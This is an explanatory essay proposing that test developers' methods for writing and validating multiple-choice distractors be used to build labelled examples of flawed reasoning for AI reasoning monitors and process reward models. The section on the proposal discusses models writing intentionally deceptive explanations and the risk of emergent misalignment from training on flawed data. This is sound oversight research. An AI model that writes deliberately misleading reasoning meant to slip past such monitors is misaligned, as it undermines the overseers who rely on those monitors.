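# Using educational distractor design to build training data for detecting flawed AI reasoning

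## Wrong answers in tests and flawed steps in AI reasoning

Distractor design is the part of educational testing that deals with the wrong options in multiple-choice questions. Test developers base these options on mistakes that students often make, then use students' responses to check that each option attracts the students it should. Researchers who work on AI oversight have a related need for many examples of faulty reasoning with the fault marked, which they use to train and test programs that flag faults in a language model's written reasoning. The multiple-choice format goes back to a Kansas reading test of 1916, according to the review *Automatic distractor generation in multiple-choice questions*. Test developers have therefore had a long time to practise writing believable wrong answers, and some of what they know may carry over to AI oversight.

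### The parts of a multiple-choice question

A multiple-choice question has a stem, which poses the problem, and a set of options. One option is the key, which the question's author records as correct. The others are distractors, wrong options meant to attract people who lack the knowledge being tested. A practice quiz from the tutoring company Third Space Learning has the stem "Expand: 6(y-2)". The key is 6y − 12 and the distractors are 6y − 2, y − 12 and −12y. A pupil who multiplies only the first term in the bracket gets 6y − 2, sees it among the options and picks it.

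Benedetto, Taslimipoor and Buttery (2025) write in *A Survey on Automated Distractor Evaluation in Multiple-Choice Tasks* that a distractor must be plausible but objectively wrong. A good distractor attracts students who do poorly on the test but not those who do well. The most reliable way to check this is pretesting, which means giving new questions to students under exam conditions and studying which students choose which answers. The statistics that test developers compute from these responses are called item analysis.

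Olivier (1989), in *Handling Pupils' Misconceptions*, describes a school mathematics competition question that asked which of these numbers is the largest: 0.62, 0.234, 0.4, 0.31 or 0.532. The correct answer, 0.62, was chosen by 38% of pupils. Another 29% chose 0.532, which a pupil gets by treating the digits after the point as a whole number (532 is bigger than 62). A further 25% chose 0.4, which a pupil gets by reasoning that tenths are bigger than hundredths, so the shortest decimal must be the biggest. The other two options, which match neither line of reasoning, drew at most 8% between them.

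### Misconceptions and slips

The pupils who chose 0.532 were following a rule. A misconception is a stable false belief or faulty rule like theirs, and it produces the same kind of error on many problems. A slip has no faulty rule behind it. Olivier describes slips as sporadic, careless errors that both experts and novices make and that are easy to spot and correct. Misconceptions last much longer, partly because they often give correct answers. A pupil who reads decimals as whole numbers will correctly compare any two decimals of the same length, so neither pupil nor teacher will notice anything wrong.

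Both kinds of mistake occur in ordinary lessons. Gardee and Brodie (2015), in *A teacher's engagement with learner errors in her Grade 9 mathematics classroom*, counted 69 mistakes in nine videotaped lessons. They traced 55 to misconceptions and classed seven as slips. In one slip, a pupil answered 13 when asked how many times 2 goes into 36, and may have read 36 as 26. The other seven mistakes came from confusing mathematical words or misusing a calculator. The study covered one teacher's classroom, and the researchers sometimes had to guess how a pupil had reached an answer, so the proportions may well differ elsewhere.

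The cause of a regular pattern of errors is hard to infer, because the pattern need not come from a misconception. In *Mental Effort and Errors in Bracket Expansion Tasks*, Ayres (2000) gave 62 Sydney pupils the product −3 × −8x in two positions. Only one pupil got the sign wrong when it was the first multiplication in its bracket, but 19 did when it was the second. Ayres suspects that the second position put a heavier load on working memory, since pupils who didn't know the rule for signs should have made the error in both positions.

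Conversely, one wrong answer can have several possible causes. *Probe Before You Preach* (Xu and Yu, 2026) gives the example of a pupil who writes (−2)² = −4. The pupil may have squared the 2 and then attached the minus sign, multiplied −2 by 2, or made a careless mistake. Nobody can be certain which from this answer alone, but a second problem can help, because on (−3)² the first faulty rule gives −9 and the second gives −6.

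Test developers' labels are therefore hypotheses about causes, although often good ones. Eedi, an online platform for teaching mathematics, has released 1,869 questions with 5,607 distractors, 4,370 of which are labeled with a misconception. In one question, which *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026) reproduces, pupils must solve 2n + 3 ≤ 3n − 7. The correct answer is 10 ≤ n. Two of the distractors, 2 ≤ n and −4 ≤ n, have the same label, for using an operation instead of its inverse, but the error occurs at a different step in each. A pupil who adds 2n to the right-hand side instead of subtracting it gets 3 ≤ 5n − 7 and then 2 ≤ n. A pupil who subtracts 7 at the end instead of adding it gets −4 ≤ n.

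### One equation and two wrong solutions

The running example is the equation 5(2x + 3) = 35. The table shows the correct solution and two faulty ones.

| Correct | Misconception: multiply only the first term | Random edit |
|---|---|---|
| 5(2x + 3) = 35 | 5(2x + 3) = 35 | 5(2x + 3) = 35 |
| 10x + 15 = 35 | 10x + 3 = 35 | 10x + 15 = 35 |
| 10x = 20 | 10x = 32 | 10x = 21 |
| x = 2 | x = 3.2 | x = 2.1 |

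The middle column shows a well-documented mistake. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* that students "commonly distribute b to only the first term" of a bracket, and they express this as the rewriting rule A(Bx ± C) → ABx ± C. A misconception written as an exact, repeatable procedure is called a malrule. Other malrules in their collection give different wrong answers to the same equation. Multiplying only the second term gives 2x + 15 = 35 and x = 10, and adding the 5 to the bracket instead of multiplying gives x = 13.5. A test developer could turn the equation into a multiple-choice question with 2 as the key and 3.2, 10 and 13.5 as the distractors.

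The right-hand column shows the correct solution with a 20 changed to a 21. No mistaken belief about algebra leads to this error, and the 20 could just as well have been changed to 19 or 87.

A distractor is only a final answer, such as 3.2. An example of faulty reasoning also needs the steps that lead to that answer. Liu and colleagues note that student data from assessments typically contain only final answers, so someone has to write the steps.

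### Chain of thought and the systems that check it

Language models commonly write their reasoning step by step before they answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and each column of the table could be a very short example. A reasoning monitor is any system that reads another model's written reasoning and flags faults in it.

Checking only the final answer can miss flawed reasoning, because an answer can be right by luck. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, had a model insert errors into worked solutions from mathematics, physics and other technical subjects. Four of the 95 flawed solutions they kept still ended in the correct answer. For many real questions, the final answer can't be checked this way because nobody has the correct answer to compare it with.

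One widespread type of monitor is the process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. (An outcome reward model scores only the final answer.) In its basic form, as Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, set it out, the score for step t is

$$r_t = \sigma(f_\theta(x, s_{1:t}))$$

Here x is the problem, $s_{1:t}$ is the solution up to and including step t, and $f_\theta$ is a neural network that outputs one number. The function σ squeezes that number into the range between 0 and 1. For training, each step needs a label $y_t$, which is 1 if the step is sound and 0 if it is faulty. The training procedure then adjusts the network to reduce the loss

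$$-y_t \log r_t - (1-y_t)\log(1-r_t)$$

which is small when the score is close to the label and grows very large when the network is confidently wrong.

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) turns scores into a verdict by picking the earliest step that scores below 0.5. The target is the first false step, the earliest step that commits to something false. In the misconception column, that step is 10x + 3 = 35. The next line, 10x = 32, follows correctly from it, so a monitor that compared only neighbouring lines would not flag 10x = 32.

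A critic describes in words what is wrong with an answer. For the same column, it might write that the 5 must also multiply the 3. Such comments can help people as well as machines. Recchia and colleagues describe an early experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which people who saw a model's critiques beside a summary found about 50% more flaws than people working unaided. Critics and process reward models overlap, since some process reward models write a critique of a step and then use it to score the step.

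The simplest monitor is a general-purpose language model prompted to look for mistakes. It needs no special training data, but measuring how many mistakes it misses still requires test solutions whose faults are already known.

### Why labelled examples are scarce

Language models produce plenty of flawed reasoning, but researchers lack examples in which the first false step is reliably marked. The best-known collection, PRM800K, required 800,000 human judgements of individual steps to cover about 12,000 mathematics problems (*ScalePRM*, 2025), or about 67 judgements per problem.

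Harder subjects demand more time and expertise. For the medical part of *FindTheFlaws*, clinicians spent a median of 29 minutes on each question. For the part on graduate-level science, 17 of the 20 people who checked the solutions had a relevant PhD. Even so, neither of the two clinicians reached the official answer on 97 of the 319 medical questions, and Recchia and colleagues set those questions aside as unreliable.

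The usual cheaper way to label a step is to have a model finish the solution from that step many times and count how often it reaches the right final answer. If it usually does, the step is labeled sound. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes two ways this goes wrong. A capable model may write 10x + 3 = 35, correct the mistake later and still finish with x = 2, so the false step gets a good label. Or the model may make mistakes after a sound step, which then gets a bad label.

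How much the noise matters depends on the monitor's job. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a monitor, trained with no step labels and no correct answers, that was competitive with several monitors trained on human labels at picking the best of eight solutions. A monitor can do that without knowing exactly where the other seven fail. Locating the first false step is harder. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* reports that, on a benchmark for this task, a monitor trained on guessed labels scored very low and a model with large-scale step supervision scored highest. Labels therefore remain valuable for locating errors, which is what a reasoning monitor most needs to do.

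Planting errors avoids the expense. A planted error is one that a person, a program or a model puts into a solution on purpose, whereas a natural error is one that a model makes while trying to be right. Whoever plants the error in the table knows that it is in the second line, so labeling it takes no extra work. However, planted errors may not resemble natural ones.

### The proposal

Substituting the final answers back into the equation shows that both solutions are wrong, since 3.2 makes the left-hand side 47 and 2.1 makes it 36. A monitor that learned only this check would gain equally from either solution and would learn nothing about their steps.

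The argument for training a monitor on misconceptions is that the same faulty rule causes errors in every equation of the same form, and the false line looks like competent algebra. The monitor might learn to check whether a step applies its rule properly, which is where a reasoner with a misconception goes wrong. Random edits also have an advantage, because they can fall anywhere, so a monitor has to verify every line and cannot rely on recognising a short list of familiar mistakes. Deciding between these arguments requires experiments.

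The proposal to borrow from distractor design rests on three claims, and any one of them could fail while the others hold:

1. Errors built from misconceptions are more realistic than random edits.
2. Item analysis can validate them, by showing from response data which errors do their job.
3. Researchers can produce them without training a model to deceive.

The last claim depends on the difference between error and deception. A reasoner is in error when it asserts something false that it takes to be true, and it deceives when it asserts something it takes to be false so that someone else will believe it. A pupil who writes 10x + 3 = 35 is in error, but a language model that can produce the correct expansion and writes the same line on request is harder to classify. Recchia and colleagues call the flawed science solutions in their collection "intentionally deceptive explanations". There is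 also some risk of emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad or false data leads to broad bad behaviour. A short program that applies a malrule can write flawed steps without deception, because it asserts nothing, but a model may still be trained on its output.

The comparison with school testing is weakest in another respect. In a test, the pupil who multiplies only the first term is also the one drawn to the option 6y − 2, so counting the pupils who choose that option measures both how common the mistake is and how convincing it looks. The testing literature uses the word "plausible" to cover both. *The features of plausible but incorrect options* (Ludewig et al., 2023) calls a distractor plausible if it represents a common misconception and if test takers can rule it out only by using the knowledge that the test measures.

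With AI systems, one model makes the error and another fails to notice it, so typical errors, which the reasoner is likely to make, may differ from subtle errors, which the monitor is likely to miss. Multiplying only the first term is typical of pupils learning algebra but hardly typical of a frontier model in 2026, and a competent monitor would catch it at once. For its science part, *FindTheFlaws* asked experts to make errors that could fool a non-expert with time to search the internet. Those errors may be very subtle, but there is no guarantee that any model would make them on its own.

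The two properties also require different evidence. Researchers can show that an error is typical only by collecting solutions from the reasoner and counting how often the error appears. Showing that it is subtle requires testing how often the monitor misses it.

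## How test developers write wrong options and check that they work

Test developers get wrong options from interviews in which students explain their thinking, from the answers students write when they have no options to choose from, and from experts' sense of what students get wrong. *A Practical Comparison of Selected Methods of Evaluating Multiple-Choice Options* (Malec and Krzemińska-Adamek, 2020) reports that item-writing guides usually recommend using students' typical errors. Developers then pretest the options to see which ones work.

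Expert judgement is the easiest of these sources to obtain, and a Swiss study tested how reliable it is. Rogausch, Hofer and Krebs (2010), in *Rarely selected distractors in high stakes medical multiple-choice examinations*, showed 37 hospital clinicians questions from a past federal exam, with the correct answers marked, and asked which distractors candidates would most easily dismiss. On 25 of the questions, one or two of the four distractors had each attracted fewer than 1% of the real candidates. The clinicians identified one of these rarely chosen distractors 52% of the time on average. This was somewhat better than random picking, which would succeed 25% of the time on questions with one such distractor and 50% on questions with two. The clinicians' most common choice was a rarely chosen distractor on 16 of the 25 questions.

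### Cambridge English and the wrong answers it already had

Cambridge English, which produces English-language exams, uses two kinds of gap-fill task. In an open task, candidates read a short text with missing words and supply each word themselves. In a multiple-choice task, they choose each word from a set of options. Pretests of the open tasks produce long lists of wrong answers. In *An Evidence-Based Approach to Distractor Generation in Multiple-Choice Language Tests*, March, Perrett and Hubbard (2021) tried using those answers as distractors.

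The researchers took 27 open tasks with five gaps each, covering the six levels of the European language framework, from A1 (beginner) to C2. About 250 candidates, whose first languages came from at least three language families, had pretested each task. The researchers removed misspellings, foreign words and answers of more than one word, then ranked the remaining answers by frequency. The two most frequent wrong answers became the distractors at levels A1 and A2, and the three most frequent at higher levels. This produced 135 multiple-choice questions with 355 distractors, which the team pretested on 250 candidates.

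Of the 355 distractors, 88% were each chosen by at least 5% of candidates, and only one was chosen by fewer than 1%. Of the 135 questions, 128 fell within Cambridge's statistical limits.

Cambridge tells its writers to keep all the options in one grammatical category, partly so that none stands out. Two thirds of the new option sets did not do this, yet 92% of the questions with a mismatched option still passed. Some candidates chose options that a trained writer following the guidelines would not have offered. In "Naoko comes from ___ same city", 21% chose "Tokyo", a word they had seen elsewhere in the text, and in a sentence about an island with "its own weather", 13% chose "it's".

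For some gaps, March and colleagues also published how many candidates wrote a given wrong word unprompted and how many chose it when it was listed as an option.

| Gap (correct word) | Wrong word | Wrote it | Chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| I need to ask you ___ some help (for) | you | 14.7% | 2.2% |
| I need to ask you ___ some help (for) | about | 6.8% | 29.3% |
| both of ___ are famous in their city (them) | they | 7.8% | 21.9% |
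| both of ___ are famous in their city (them) | ice-cream | 3.3% | 23.5% |
| I had no idea exactly ___ to expect (what) | where | 2.0% | 5.3% |
| I had no idea exactly ___ to expect (what) | when | 0.8% | 2.1% |

The two columns show how often candidates wrote a wrong answer themselves and how often they chose it when it was printed as an option. "You" was the most common wrong answer written in its gap, but almost nobody chose it as an option, while fewer than 7% wrote "about" and nearly 30% chose it. So even on the same kind of test, people don't always fall for the errors they commonly make, much as the typical errors of AI systems aren't always subtle. March and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that a wrong answer written by at least 1% of candidates will make an effective distractor, but "you" was ineffective despite easily passing that threshold.

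The new questions were also easier than the old ones, by an average of 9.5 points on a difficulty scale with targets from 32 at A1 to 84 at C2. For the gap in the last two rows, 10% of candidates could supply "what" but 90% could recognise it. The researchers can't tell how much of the drop in difficulty came from the change of format and how much from the unusual distractors. They propose having trained writers produce conventional distractors for the same texts, without seeing the existing ones, and pretesting those too. That experiment would also show whether students' own errors make better distractors than experts' guesses, which the project did not test.

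The three researchers, who all worked at Cambridge, called the results very positive and argued for exploring the method further, with larger studies to confirm it. That seems fair, since the project shows that recycled wrong answers usually attract candidates. It offers less evidence about why they do, because a list of wrong words doesn't include the reasons behind them.

### Interviews and the Force Concept Inventory

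The Force Concept Inventory, a physics test whose developers did ask for reasons, has about 30 questions in everyday language on force and motion. About half of them come from an earlier test, according to PhysPort's *Force Concept Inventory (FCI)*, a guide for physics teachers. The earlier test's developers used students' free answers to write the questions, had experts review them, refined them through interviews and gave them to more than 1,000 students.

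*Force Concept Inventory* (Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer, 1992) lists 28 misconceptions and, for each one, the options that suggest a student holds it. One question asks about a car pushing a truck. By Newton's third law, the car and truck exert equal forces on each other, but students who believe that the more active object pushes harder choose the option in which the car exerts the greater force. A single option can also suggest more than one misconception, such as two different ones about gravity.

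Swackhamer interviewed 20 school students about their choices and found that they had firm reasons for most of them, which closely matched the reasons students had given in earlier interviews. Students who understood the relevant concept rarely chose a wrong option. But students fairly often chose the right option for a wrong reason, so Hestenes and colleagues treat a score as an upper limit on understanding. On one question, a student could reach the correct answer by reasoning that the stronger force wins. That question separated strong students from weak ones poorly, and Hestenes and colleagues concluded that it could be dropped.

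Even carefully researched options can miss common errors. Rebello and Zollman (2004), in *The effect of distracters on student performance on the force concept inventory*, gave 238 university students four of the inventory's questions, some with options and some without. On three of the four, the share of correct answers differed by no more than seven percentage points between formats, but the wrong answers differed much more. On one question, the most common wrong answer among students writing freely, given by 28%, was not among the printed options, and one printed option drew no responses. When the researchers added the missing answers as new distractors, a sizeable share of students chose them. The students were mostly future doctors and vets in Kansas, tested about a decade after the original work, so distractors probably need checking again for each new population.

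Rebello and Zollman also describe an experiment by Schecker and Gerdes that raises doubts about how stable misconceptions are. Of 87 students asked about a golf ball in flight, 42 included a force in the direction of motion, a classic misconception. When asked the same question about a football, 23 of those 42 left the force out. An option that matches a real misconception can therefore fail to attract many of the students who hold it when the wording of the question changes.

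### Options that only resemble the key

A quicker way to write distractors is to alter the key slightly. For the equation 5(2x + 3) = 35, whose solution is 2, a writer might offer plausible options such as −2, 2.1 and 20. A pupil who multiplies only the first term in the bracket gets 3.2, doesn't see it among the options, and knows that something went wrong. The pupil may then check the working or guess, and either way the test developer learns nothing about the misconception.

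Resemblance can sometimes be useful. The vocabulary test that Ludewig et al. analysed asks German fourth graders to find the closest synonym of a word. Wrong options that were spelled like the word, or associated with it in meaning, mostly misled weaker pupils and made the questions better at separating weak pupils from strong ones. A synonym test is meant to catch pupils who mistake similar spelling or a loose association for the same meaning.

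Partial correctness had the opposite effect. If the word is "king" and the key is "monarch", "crown" is a doubtful distractor because people use "the crown" to mean the king. Strong pupils know this, and some will choose "crown". On 7 of the 25 questions, the most able 1% of pupils had no more than a 75% chance of picking any one option. Ludewig et al. advise writers to look for options that are distracting but clearly incorrect.

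### Item analysis on one question

In an invented example, 200 pupils take an algebra test that includes the equation above, with the key and three misconception-based distractors as options. The test developer ranks the pupils by total score and compares the top 27% with the bottom 27%, a conventional cut that gives two groups of 54.

| Option | Top 54 | Bottom 54 | Discrimination | Share of both groups |
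|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 2 (key) | 40 | 18 | +0.41 | 54% |
| B: 3.2 (multiplies only the first term) | 4 | 20 | −0.30 | 22% |
| C: 10 (multiplies only the second term) | 9 | 15 | −0.11 | 22% |
| D: 13.5 (adds the 5 to the bracket) | 1 | 1 | 0.00 | 2% |

An option's discrimination is the share of the top group choosing it minus the share of the bottom group choosing it:

$$d = \frac{\text{top} - \text{bottom}}{54}$$

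For the key this gives (40 − 18)/54, or about +0.41. A key should have a positive value and a distractor a negative one.

Every pupil chooses exactly one option, so the four values must add up to zero, and any gain for the key among strong pupils must equal the distractors' combined loss. Here the key has 22 more takers in the top group than in the bottom group, and B accounts for 16 of those 22. B is working as a distractor because it attracts more weak pupils than strong ones, and more of the bottom group chose it than chose the correct answer.

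Removing D would barely change how the question performs and would make it slightly quicker to read. Its value of zero comes from only two pupils, one in each group, who may well have been guessing. Perhaps few pupils make this mistake, or perhaps those who do are put off by seeing 13.5.

The most common test of a distractor considers only how many test takers choose it and ignores discrimination. Under the 5% rule, a distractor functions if at least 5% of test takers choose it, although some authors set the threshold at 7%. D fails, while B and C pass. But B and C each attracted 24 pupils, so the 5% rule cannot show that B discriminates much better.

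Response data can show that option B attracts the students it was written to attract, but test developers need interviews or written working to show that those students multiplied only the first term.

### Using everyone's score

Comparing two groups throws away the middle 92 pupils. The point-biserial correlation uses all of them. It is an ordinary correlation between total score and a variable that is 1 for pupils who chose the option and 0 for everyone else:

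$$r = \frac{M_1 - M_0}{S}\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

$M_1$ is the mean score of the pupils who chose the option, $M_0$ is the mean score of the others, $S$ is the standard deviation of all the scores, and $p$ is the share of pupils who chose the option. Dividing by $S$ removes the units, and the square root shrinks the result when very few or nearly all pupils chose the option.

For a distractor, this formula has a flaw that Malec and Krzemińska-Adamek take from earlier work by Attali and Fraenkel. "Everyone else" includes pupils who fell for the other distractors. The corrected version leaves them out and compares those who chose the distractor only with those who chose the key:

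$$r_{DC} = \frac{M_D - M_{DC}}{S_{DC}}\sqrt{\frac{P_D}{P_C}}$$

$M_D$ is the mean score of those who chose the distractor. $M_{DC}$ and $S_{DC}$ are the mean and standard deviation of scores for everyone who chose either the distractor or the key, and $P_D$ and $P_C$ are the shares who chose the distractor and the key, respectively.

As a rough illustration, if each pupil in the top group scores 1 and each pupil in the bottom group scores 0, the ordinary formula gives −0.13 for option C and the corrected formula gives −0.29. The ordinary formula makes C look less effective because it compares the pupils who chose C with a group that includes those who chose B, who are even weaker. In Malec and Krzemińska-Adamek's data, the two formulas differed by 0.16 on average.

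Test developers also draw trace lines, which plot the share of pupils choosing an option against total score and can show patterns that a single number hides. The line should rise for the correct answer and usually falls for a good distractor. *Replicating analyses of item response curves* (2021) plots these lines for 6,584 American students on another physics test. On one question, the most popular wrong option matches the common idea that the force on an object is proportional to its velocity.

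Some distractors are instead chosen most often by pupils of average ability. Ludewig et al. found this pattern for distractors related in meaning to the tested word, when that word was common and the options were rare. Weaker pupils may not know enough to be tempted. Such a distractor could draw equal numbers from the top and bottom groups and so have a discrimination of zero, the same as D, while misleading a large part of the class.

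### Bock's nominal response model

The statistician R. Darrell Bock published a model in 1972 that describes all the trace lines of a question at once. Ludewig et al. fitted it to the answers of 924 pupils. The probability that a pupil of ability θ chooses option k is

$$P_k(\theta) = \frac{e^{a_k\theta + c_k}}{\sum_j e^{a_j\theta + c_j}}$$

Each option has a slope $a_k$ and an intercept $c_k$. The exponential turns each option's total into a positive number, and dividing by the sum of these numbers over all the options makes the probabilities add up to 1. The model is called nominal because it can be used without specifying which option is correct or how the wrong ones rank.

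The parameters are easier to read when two options are compared. The denominators cancel, which leaves

$$\ln\frac{P_B}{P_A} = (a_B - a_A)\theta + (c_B - c_A)$$

In the algebra question, suppose the top group has ability +1 and the bottom group −1. The ratio of B to A is 4/40 at the top and 20/18 at the bottom. Solving the two equations gives a slope difference of about −1.20 and an intercept difference of about −1.10. The negative slope difference means the ratio of B to A, the key, falls as ability rises. At θ = 0, halfway between the groups, the model predicts one pupil choosing B for every three choosing A.

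Test takers at the top of the ability range are most likely to choose the option with the highest slope, and those at the bottom are most likely to choose the one with the lowest. An option with a slope in between can peak in the middle, so the model can represent the humps that a comparison of two groups misses. Estimating the two parameters for each option requires enough people to choose it, and very few choose a distractor such as D. Plain trace lines need much less computing and often show a similar pattern.

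### How often distractors fail in real exams

Human-written distractors often fail, even in professional exams. Rogausch and colleagues examined 737 questions with four distractors each from the Swiss federal medical exams of 2005 to 2007. Of these distractors, 68% attracted fewer than 5% of candidates, and 7% attracted nobody. Only 21 questions had four distractors that each attracted at least 5%. *An investigation into the optimal number of distractors in single-best answer exams* (Kilgour and Tayyaba, 2015) found a similar pattern in 480 questions. On average, 1.82 of the four distractors worked, and on 14% of the questions none did.

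Recent exams have the same trouble. Anschuetz, Stricker and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented versus expert-authored multiple-choice questions*, analysed a Swiss specialist exam in gynaecology and obstetrics. Among the more senior candidates, 2 of 11 new expert-written questions had no working distractor, and neither did 5 of 56 questions reused from earlier exams. (The figure for questions drafted with a language model was 6 of 11.)

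Easy questions explain part of this failure. If 90% of candidates know the answer, the remaining 10% are too few for three distractors to get 5% each. *Examining distractor qualities of pediatrics subject tests from a national assessment* compares the 5% rule with a cut-off adjusted for each question's difficulty. The adjusted rule flagged fewer distractors, but 17 of the 19 questions still had at least one flagged. Rogausch and colleagues argue that 1% is a fairer threshold for well-prepared candidates, since usually no more than 5% of them fail the exam. They also found that the few candidates who chose the rarest distractors tended to be especially weak, so an option can fail the 5% rule and still help identify weak candidates.

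In some exams, however, most distractors work. *Relations of the Number of Functioning Distractors With the Item Difficulty Index* reports that 84% of distractors worked in a 200-question exam taken by 400 people, but 11% attracted more strong candidates than weak ones. Questions with three working distractors had a mean discrimination of 0.51, compared with 0.23 for questions with one. *Evaluating single-best-answer questions in dental materials education* reports a correlation of 0.53 between working distractors and discrimination across 691 questions. Part of this link is built in, because a key can only discriminate if some distractor draws weaker candidates away from it.

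One response is to write fewer options. Michael Rodriguez combined 80 years of research on the subject in 2005 and concluded that a question should have three options, because in most cases only three are feasible. Ohio State University's *How Many Options Should a Multiple-choice Question Have?* (2018) gives its teachers the same advice. A randomised study, *Reducing the Number of Distractors in Multiple-Choice Questions*, supports it. Questions with two distractors were about as difficult as questions with three and discriminated about as well. All the distractors worked in 39% of the questions with two and 18% of the questions with three.

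The advice has exceptions. In *A generative AI-driven interactive listening assessment task*, 150 listening questions discriminated slightly better with five options than with four (0.25 versus 0.22), and test takers needed only about two seconds more. The difference held for both easy and hard questions. An extra distractor seems worth adding if it is good, but most writers can't produce more than two good ones.

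### What happened to 910 pilot questions

What test developers reject can depend on which statistic they use. Malec and Krzemińska-Adamek compared several statistics on 910 three-option questions for a test of English, each answered by more than 400 teenage learners. They began with six criteria. The key's point-biserial had to be at least 0.30, and each distractor's corrected point-biserial had to be below −0.10. Learners who chose the key had to outscore those who chose any distractor by at least five points on average. Each distractor had to attract at least 10% of the bottom group and less than a third of the top group. Finally, a chi-square test had to show that each option's trace line was not flat.

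Together these criteria rejected 574 of the 910 questions. The chi-square test alone accounted for 248 of the rejections, and some of them looked wrong. One distractor had 26, 24, 22, 16 and 14 takers in five groups ordered from weakest to strongest, a steady decline, and its corrected point-biserial was a good −0.31. The chi-square test rejected it because the test measures only whether the five counts differ by more than chance would explain. It ignores their order, even though a steady decline is much stronger evidence that a distractor works than the same counts shuffled.

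The researchers dropped the test. They also dropped the comparison of average scores, which was nearly redundant with the corrected point-biserial. The comparison rejected 139 questions and the point-biserial rejected 133, with 129 rejected by both. To make up for the lost strictness, they lowered the limit for distractors to −0.15. The final four criteria rejected 345 questions, or 38%, and left 565 from which to choose the 360 they needed.

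A developer's choice of statistics can therefore change the verdict on hundreds of questions. The cut-offs are conventions, and Malec and Krzemińska-Adamek say other tests may need different ones. They also consider the numbers less important than a careful reading of each question.

### Trick options and wrong keys

Trick options are easy to write and reliably attract people. Suppose the algebra question asked for the value of 2x instead of x, and offered both 4 and 2. Many pupils who solved the equation correctly would choose 2 because they skimmed the last few words. The option would pass the 5% rule, but it would measure careful reading, and pupils who know the algebra would lose marks. This is why guidelines ask for distractors that are plausible but plainly wrong, and why Malec and Krzemińska-Adamek reject any question with a distractor that a third of the top group chooses.

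Test developers can write trick questions by accident. Hestenes and colleagues interviewed 16 graduate students in physics and found that ten had moderate to severe difficulty understanding the English text, usually because they overlooked small words such as prepositions. The researchers liked two questions but dropped them because people misread them more often than not.

The most alarming result in item analysis is a key with negative discrimination, where weak students choose the "correct" answer more often than strong students do. Malec and Krzemińska-Adamek give an example in which 70% of low scorers but only 20% of high scorers chose the key, while 30% of low scorers and 80% of high scorers chose one of the distractors. The most likely explanation is that someone recorded the wrong option as correct. If B were wrongly recorded as the key to the algebra question, the key's discrimination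 would be −0.30, and the supposed distractor A would have a discrimination of +0.41.

Alternatively, the question may be ambiguous or have a second defensible answer that only well-informed students notice. The statistics cannot show which explanation is correct, so someone has to solve the question.

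## Student errors written as programs

Response data can identify the wrong answers that attract weaker pupils, but not the reasoning behind them. In the 1970s, John Seely Brown and Richard Burton tried to recover that reasoning by writing pupils' faulty procedures as computer programs. If a program gave the same wrong answers as a pupil, digit for digit, it was a candidate explanation of what the pupil was doing. In *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills* (1978), Brown and Burton wrote that their system, BUGGY, was meant to explain why a pupil makes a mistake as well as identify it.

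### A small change to a correct procedure

Brown and Burton borrowed the word "bug" from computing to name a faulty variant of a procedure. Later researchers also call this a malrule. According to Brown and VanLehn's *Repair Theory* (1980), pupils' systematic errors nearly always come from small changes to the correct procedure.

Column subtraction starts at the right and works left. Leaving aside the special case of borrowing from a zero, a pupil does the following in each column:

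1. If the top digit is smaller than the bottom digit, take 1 from the top digit of the next column to the left.
2. If step 1 applied, add 10 to the top digit of the current column.
3. Subtract the bottom digit from the top digit and write down the result.

Deleting step 1 produces a bug called Borrow-No-Decrement, in which the pupil borrows ten but doesn't subtract one from the column to the left. The table shows its effect on 408 − 384.

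| Column | Correct procedure | Step 1 deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Ones | 8 − 4 = 4 | 8 − 4 = 4 |
| Tens | 0 is less than 8, so the 4 becomes 3 and the 0 becomes 10; 10 − 8 = 2 | 0 is less than 8, so the 0 becomes 10; 10 − 8 = 2 |
| Hundreds | 3 − 3 = 0 | 4 − 3 = 1 |
| Answer | 24 | 124 |

A bug also predicts the pupil's answers to other problems. This one predicts 45 for 561 − 526, where the correct answer is 35. For 458 − 324 it predicts the correct answer, 134, because no column needs borrowing.

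One matching answer is weak evidence that a pupil has a particular bug. A pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger, whichever is on top, also gets 45 for 561 − 526, and gets 184 for 408 − 384. Brown and VanLehn attributed a bug to a pupil only if it explained the pupil's answers on an entire test.

### How many pupils the bugs explained

Burton later automated the diagnosis in a program called Debuggy. Researchers used it to analyse the work of thousands of pupils and found 76 subtraction bugs, according to *Felicity Conditions for Human Skill Acquisition* (VanLehn, 1983). Similar studies found 68 bugs in adding fractions and 57 in adding and subtracting signed numbers.

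VanLehn also reports on the errors of 134 American third graders tested late in the school year. About 10% made no errors, and another 46% knew the correct procedure and made only slips. A consistent bug or set of bugs explained the errors of 34 pupils (26%). Another 14 pupils switched between bugs during the test, and the errors of the remaining 11 could not be explained.

Fixed bugs accounted for the errors of 34 (58%) of the 59 pupils whose errors went beyond slips. *The Trouble With Error Patterns* (Orey and Burton, 1992) similarly reports that subtraction diagnosis programs in general failed to diagnose about half of the children they analysed. The share of pupils with bugs depends on when they take the test. VanLehn found that more than half had bugs early in third grade, before they had learned the whole procedure.

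Debuggy's diagnoses may also miss a lot about the pupils it does classify. Orey (1987), in *Error Patterns*, tested five eight-year-olds on paper and then interviewed them while they worked on subtraction tasks. The bugs in their written answers had no clear connection with the understanding they showed in the interviews. Five children are too few to settle this, but the result fits a limitation of the method, which analyzes only answers.

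### Where bugs come from

VanLehn (1987) stresses in *Towards a Theory of Impasse-driven Learning* that bugs are a notation for errors, not an explanation of them. Brown and VanLehn's explanation, repair theory, begins with a pupil who is missing part of a procedure. When the pupil reaches an impasse, a step that seems impossible to carry out, the pupil does not stop as a computer program would, but improvises a way past it, called a repair.

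Suppose a pupil who has never learned to borrow reaches the tens column of 408 − 384 and has to take 8 from 0. The pupil might stop there, leaving only the 4 in the ones column. Other repairs are to leave the tens column blank, to swap the digits and get 184, or to decide that taking 8 from 0 leaves nothing and get 104. Researchers had observed all four bugs in pupils' work. Borrow-No-Decrement has a simpler origin: the pupil leaves out the first half of borrowing, which never makes a later step impossible, and so carries on without noticing a problem.

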